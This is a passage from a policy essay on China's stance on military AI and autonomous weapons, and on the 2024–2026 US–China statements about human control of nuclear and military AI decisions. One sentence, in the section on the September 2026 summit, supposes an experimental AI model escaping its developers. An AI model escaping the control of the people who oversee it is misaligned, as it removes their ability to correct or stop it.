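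The last heading follows from the first, because if one country's superiority is the danger, then helping others catch up is stabilising and withholding technology from them makes matters worse. Washington takes the opposite view, and in October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips to China, citing their military uses. Export controls are among the few ways to slow a rival's military AI without sending inspectors, so China's objection to them removes one of the more practical tools for limiting an arms race. Beijing could fairly reply that these controls limit China but not the United States.

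### Which autonomous weapons would China ban?

Critics soon noticed how much the paper permits. A 2021 commentary on the technology site The Next Web, *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons*, called the paper "gibberish" that avoided any restriction on machines that choose their own targets and fire on them. That goes a little too far, because requiring that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time does restrict it, if only loosely. The commentary added that the United States had no law against autonomous weapons either.

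It also quoted the analyst Megha Pardhi, who thought that Beijing wanted to "be seen as a responsible state" and might fear it could not catch up with its rivals. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, likewise says in *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* that Beijing wants to appear responsible. Any government's position paper probably reflects concern for its image. Fear of falling behind is easier to check. By Yuan's account, China has been catching up, yet Beijing's wording has hardly changed, so that fear can't be the whole explanation.

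The Chinese reply is that states have a legitimate right to defend themselves. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for the CCW's expert group, warns that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence capabilities. China proposes instead to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five characteristics:

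- It carries a sufficiently lethal payload.
- It operates without human intervention or control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggests a treaty against weapons with all five characteristics, modelled on the CCW's protocol against blinding lasers. Such a treaty would restrict most armed forces very little, because a weapon that kills regardless of target already breaks the laws of war, and few commanders would want one they couldn't stop. The treaty would not ban a swarm of drones that hunted tanks without supervision if the swarm had an off switch. The swarm might then count as acceptable, since China allows acceptable weapons a high degree of autonomy as long as they remain under human control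 and people can suspend them. Each country would choose its own measures for regulating acceptable weapons.

Some weapons would also fit neither category. A drone that nobody could recall, but that attacked only tanks, would lack at least one of the five characteristics, so the ban would not cover it. It would not count as acceptable either, and China doesn't explain how it should be treated.

The narrow definition has a reasonable defence. China argues that the broader the discussion, the more governments will disagree and the less likely they are to achieve anything. It also wants to distinguish offensive systems from defensive ones, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles and may have to fire before a person can approve it.

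For strategic stability, the working paper's larger omission is the risk from reconnaissance. China says that autonomy causes no humanitarian concern when it is outside the "killing chain", and gives reconnaissance drones as an example. That is sensible in a discussion about protecting civilians, but Li Xiang feared reconnaissance most, because it could expose China's nuclear missiles without killing anyone. A treaty of the kind China proposed at the CCW would not address that risk.

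### The 2025 documents

In April 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again addressed military AI as a whole, in a submission to the United Nations titled *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). It repeated its request that major countries not seek absolute military advantage, this time adding the words "through AI", and also asked them not to undermine others' legitimate security interests. The main new idea was a system for testing and assessing military AI according to its level of risk. The submission did not mention strategic stability or the ability to suspend weapons at any time, but it cited the 2021 paper with approval, so the ministry had probably not abandoned either idea.

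The arms control white paper of November 2025 is longer, and it has more authority because it comes from China's cabinet. Rust (2025) notes in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that it was the first of its kind since 2005. Jiang points out that it was also the first to devote a chapter to security in emerging fields such as space, cyberspace and AI, and reads this as a sign that Beijing intends to take a leading part in writing the rules.

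The opening chapter of the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) comes closest to linking AI and nuclear weapons. It accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority". It also says that missile defence and the military use of space, cyberspace and AI are changing the relationship between strategic offence and defence, which poses new challenges to global strategic stability. This is the official version of what Chinese scholars had been writing since 2018, but it is only two sentences long and doesn't explain how these technologies would undermine stability.

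The section on China's own nuclear policy doesn't mention AI. In it, China says it is improving its early warning, command and control, and rapid response, the functions in which Chinese experts expect AI to be both useful and risky. China also says that its command is highly centralised and that units follow the Central Military Commission's orders exactly. The section doesn't repeat what Xi and Biden affirmed a year earlier about human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

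A separate section on military AI restates the 2021 principles and gives a new reason for human control, which is to prevent "unauthorized actions". China then declares in a single sentence that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and that it "advances its military intelligence", meaning that it equips its armed forces with AI, not that it spies. China seems to distinguish modernising from racing by purpose, so that meeting its own needs doesn't count as racing but trying to outdo another country does. The two can look identical from outside, especially as China says "global military revolution trends" help guide its modernisation.

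The white paper's part on AI again leaves out verification, though China supports it elsewhere in the document. China wants an internationally verifiable ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, and a binding protocol with effective verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. It also demands that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals reduce them verifiably. So Beijing doesn't object to verification in general. AI is harder to verify because an inspector who finds an off switch in a drone's software can't be sure that it will still be there the next day, though China doesn't make this argument. On its own nuclear weapons, China says that openness about intentions and policies matters most in practice, and its statements on military AI offer much the same kind of openness.

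### The statements of 2026

Chinese officials became more pointed in 2026. In March a journalist asked the defence ministry about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), the spokesman Jiang Bin replied that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies risked "technological runaway". He also opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". For "dominance", the Chinese text in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* uses the word for "hegemony", which is harsher than the foreign ministry's usual "advantage".

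Diplomats kept closer to the older language. According to Fudan University (2026), the disarmament ambassador Shen Jian told a UN meeting in June that military AI had become an irreversible trend, and he stressed preventing risks. China was evidently not asking anyone to give up the technology. In September Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that countries should avoid strategic miscalculation and arms races, and that humans must always keep the final decision. He also complained, as in 2021, about exclusive technological blocs, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

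A speech on 8 October by Sun Xiaobo, head of arms control at the foreign ministry, is the clearest evidence that Beijing has the United States in mind. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) lists his four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. He also said that countries should not use AI to seek absolute military superiority. Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026) reports that earlier in the speech he called the United States "obsessed with absolute strategic advantages" and criticised its Golden Dome missile defence. In a Chinese report on the Ningbo news site 中国宁波网, *中国代表：日本已成为威胁地区和平稳定的突出因素* (2026), the two phrases differ by a single word, with "military" in the one about AI and "strategic" in the one about the United States.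 The request to "major countries" is formally addressed to China as well, but Sun applied it only to Washington.

Eight days later Li Chijiang, now the disarmament ambassador, spoke to the same UN committee about nuclear weapons. He criticised nuclear first-use policies and again called on the United States to make deep cuts to its nuclear arsenal. Xinhua's report of the speech, *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026), contains nothing about AI. Apart from the opening of the white paper, Beijing has mostly treated military AI and nuclear weapons as separate subjects.

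China's *Working paper* (2025) called the CCW the most appropriate place to discuss autonomous weapons and supported decisions by consensus, which give every member a veto. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards from a draft in September, including human review of targets identified by AI before an attack. When the next review conference ended on 21 November, members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal status, because Russia refused the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) blames those two countries and does not name China. That is to China's credit, but because others used their vetoes, China did not have to reveal how strong a treaty it would accept.

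### Chinese and American practice

China's armed forces write about AI in more competitive terms than its diplomats do. A week before Sun's speech, PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* (2026) called AI the strategic high ground of military competition between great powers, though it warned that better technology does not automatically win battles. In November, PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) called studying how AI strengthens armed forces a key to gaining operational advantage. Diplomats use the same Chinese word for advantage, so what the military wants differs from what the foreign ministry condemns only by the word "absolute". China Policy's *military AI key to future wars* quotes an expert in another official newspaper who urged China to use the technology to "overtake on the bend".

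The evidence includes hardware as well as newspaper essays. At the parade in Beijing in September 2025, the People's Liberation Army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots, though the parade didn't show how much these machines can do without an operator. The ocean sensors that Yuan describes are meant eventually to track American submarines, so they are more directly relevant to China's own request to protect the strategic balance.

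This makes the denial of an arms race hard to accept at face value, though it doesn't show that China has, or is close to, an absolute military advantage. Outsiders cannot judge whether Chinese weapons meet the standard of human control, because the white paper names no directive or procedure for putting the principle into practice.

The United States does worse on some of the same points. President Trump made American dominance in AI official policy by executive order in January 2025. AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) reported that his administration has sought unconditional military use of AI companies' products and blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let its Claude model be used for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare. Golden Dome fits the Chinese description of a search for superiority quite well.

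Washington has published rules on human control of weapons, but China has published no equivalent directive for American diplomats to examine. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires human judgement in checking autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, but Tan reported that the new version had still not appeared in late September. If the new version weakens those requirements, Chinese diplomats will be able to compare it with the old one clause by clause.

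## What have China and the United States agreed about human control of nuclear weapons?

The United States promised to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons before it asked China to do the same. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had jointly made a similar commitment that summer, for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States would welcome a matching statement from China and Russia.

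China made no such statement for another six months. In July it suspended official arms control talks. China was still asking the other nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which none of the three Western states has done. In a White House transcript from that November, a reporter said China had recently refused to sign a text from a summit on military AI in Seoul, and described the text as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, did not dispute the account but said he could not speak for Chinese decision-making.

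### The sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House reported in its summary of the meeting that the two had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry included a matching sentence in its own summary. The Biden–Xi agreement, as people often call it, consists only of these two sentences. It is unsigned and has no legal force.

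The matching wording is still significant, because each government usually fills its readout with its own complaints. The American readout also covers Biden's objections to Chinese cyberattacks, trade practices and support for Russia's defence industry. When a reporter suggested to Sullivan that the two sides had obviously negotiated the sentence in advance, he said only that they did not have this agreement when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and now they did.

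Sullivan called it the first time that the United States and China had made this statement. The claim is about the two countries together, since Washington had already made its own pledge in 2022. That pledge was broader, covering the actions that inform a nuclear decision and those that carry it out, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision.

The readout has a second, vaguer sentence about military AI in general, in which the leaders stressed the need to weigh its risks and develop it prudently. According to the readout, each country had also co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. Both resolutions, however, concerned civilian uses.

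### What a person could still decide

A nuclear decision might begin when an infrared satellite detects a hot spot over the ocean and software classifies it as a missile launch. A second program combines that signal with radar data and intelligence reports, and estimates where the missile is going and whether more will follow. A third ranks the possible responses by how many enemy weapons each would destroy. An officer briefs the leader, who has a few minutes to choose. The leader gives an order, a communications network authenticates it and carries it to the missile crews, and they launch.

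AI could do nearly all of this work without breaching the Lima statement, as long as the leader gives the order. It could also choose which facts and options the leader sees. If AI showed a president only three options, all of them nuclear, the president's choice would still count as human control in the sense the two governments affirmed.

A worked example shows how much the earlier steps matter. Suppose that on a tense day the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, but it also raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 days without an attack. After an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9 per cent, because false alarms are roughly ten times as common as attacks. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. But if both systems rely on the same AI model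 and make the same mistakes, the second alarm leaves the chance near 9 per cent. In both cases an officer could truthfully tell the leader that two systems had raised an alarm.

The leader might ask whether the systems are really independent, but would need someone in the room who knew the answer, and time to hear it. China is moving towards launching a counterstrike before the first warhead lands, which leaves less time, and the United States has long kept the option of launching under attack.

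A leader could also order in peacetime that missiles launch automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions and communications with the capital fail. A person would have made the decision, perhaps years earlier, but nobody could reconsider it before the launch. Most people would say this is not human control. The Lima sentence doesn't settle the question, and neither government has published a definition that would.

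Finally, the sentence leaves out conventional uses of AI that could endanger nuclear forces, such as tracking the other country's mobile missiles or submarines.

### Is the sentence trivial?

Sullivan gave this view some support when he told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. Leaders have strong selfish reasons to keep that power, and China's government already describes its nuclear command as highly centralised. It is hard to name anything that either military had to stop doing after the Lima agreement. The two countries also could not check each other's compliance, because the relevant software and procedures are among their best-kept secrets.

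According to Jiang Tianjiao, some Chinese experts see no-first-use as the real remedy. They might add that the sentence on human control addresses the wrong problem, because a promise not to use nuclear weapons first is worth much more than a promise that a human will decide whether to use them. But a country that sincerely promises not to strike first could still retaliate against an attack that never happened.

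Sullivan responded to the charge that the agreement was trivial by saying that governments "need to start somewhere" and build on basic principles. He saw a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He distinguished reducing nuclear risk, by which he meant practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, from arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. China had refused to discuss its numbers, so it was sensible to begin with a principle that required none.

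Li Bin saw no major obstacle to such an agreement, which may mean that it required neither country to give up anything important. But Li also found fear of accidental escalation among Chinese scholars, which suggests that at least some of them thought the agreement addressed a real danger.

The sentence may be most useful inside each country's bureaucracy. Saalman had found little or nothing in Chinese technical writing about keeping a human in the loop. An officer who wants a new warning system to let people question its warnings can now cite the head of state. American diplomats can use the sentence to ask further questions, such as whether China also thinks a person should check a warning before it reaches the leader. Both uses are plausible, but there is no public evidence of either yet.

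In Lima, China accepted a specific nuclear principle only four months after suspending arms control talks over Taiwan. Beijing's wish to settle political relations before nuclear ones is therefore not absolute, at least when the principle requires little sacrifice and no disclosure.

### The dialogue moves to the trade negotiators

Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurance that the Trump administration would continue the work. That administration took up AI with China in 2026, but in a different setting. The two governments had held the first round of their AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the American side of the earlier talks as led jointly by the National Security Council and the State Department, with an emphasis on managing risk. China seemed to treat the talks more as a way to steady the whole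 relationship, much like past climate talks.

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to a Fudan University analysis that month, the countries' trade teams were now the main coordinators on AI because they had the most regular contact, and the talks would probably lean towards export controls and the governance of AI models.

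That forecast looks sound. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York before the September summit. At that meeting, American officials proposed a dialogue that would let each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Finance and trade officials can negotiate such a mechanism, but they don't run nuclear forces and are unlikely to know how a warning reaches the president or the Central Military Commission.

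### Two versions of the Washington summit

After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. However, the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026".

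Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", a term specialists normally use for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, yet the Chinese text kept the old one. This disagreement is probably about branding, but it could cause trouble later. A radar program that misclassifies a flock of birds is AI, but few engineers would call it superintelligence, so an official who didn't want to report the error could say that the channel was meant for something else.

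The bigger difference from Lima is in what people are supposed to control. Lonergan quotes a Chinese readout from September in which Beijing affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", and she thinks it echoes the 2024 sentence. The resemblance is fairly weak, because the two governments said in Lima that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the September wording is about AI in general and could refer to a drone, a chatbot or an experimental model that escapes its developers. Lonergan herself points out that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. Neither government's announcement of the dialogue and the channel mentions nuclear weapons.

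Lonergan regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. They include no enforcement or verification and don't limit what either country builds. A Tsinghua University scholar has favoured a narrow arrangement of this kind, warning that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack.

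Public statements about the new channel give less detail than a Cold War precedent did. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, should this create a risk of nuclear war. An officer could tell from that text when to call the other side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements do not identify who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert. A government using it would also have to admit that its software had failed, which it would be most reluctant to do if the software belonged to its nuclear forces.

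For that reason, the two governments' agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications may matter more for nuclear risk. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to this at the summit. Commanders who can reach each other quickly can ask about a strange signal, whether or not AI caused it.

### What did Xi and Trump agree in Shenzhen?

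In a speech on 10 November, excerpted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". According to the same report, Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

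Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached a very important understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing the understanding in different ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He later said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

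The parts of Bessent's description set different rules. The first would require a person in every decision, including when a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile. The others apply only to major actions, and Bessent did not define "major". Using a nuclear weapon would count as major under any definition, so the understanding would cover the Lima case and also large conventional attacks. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because someone who starts an operation in the morning and leaves the software to choose targets all day has been involved in launching it.

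The Chinese report of the meeting does not confirm his account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. Xinhua's fuller Chinese-language report places this remark among Xi's own statements, outside the paragraph on what the two sides agreed, which covers an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". The report also says that Trump wants more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", a different term for AI from the one Xi uses.

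Xi may well have agreed when Trump raised the issue, despite the omission. Chinese officials have called for human control of weapons since 2021, and Beijing leaves things out of readouts for many reasons. But the evidence for a shared commitment is much weaker than it was in Lima, where both governments published the same sentence. This time the evidence is Bessent's televised account of a conversation, though the commitment he described is broader.

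Trump described a still broader agreement on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. A day earlier, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had reported that he opposed worldwide rules. The two positions are compatible if he wants rules only for the United States and China, but he has not published any such rules. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

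It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November, and neither the Chinese readouts from Shenzhen nor the Reuters account of Bessent's interview mentions a session. The governments might count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. As of early December, the next scheduled opportunity was the fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known unfinished business for that meeting was tariffs.
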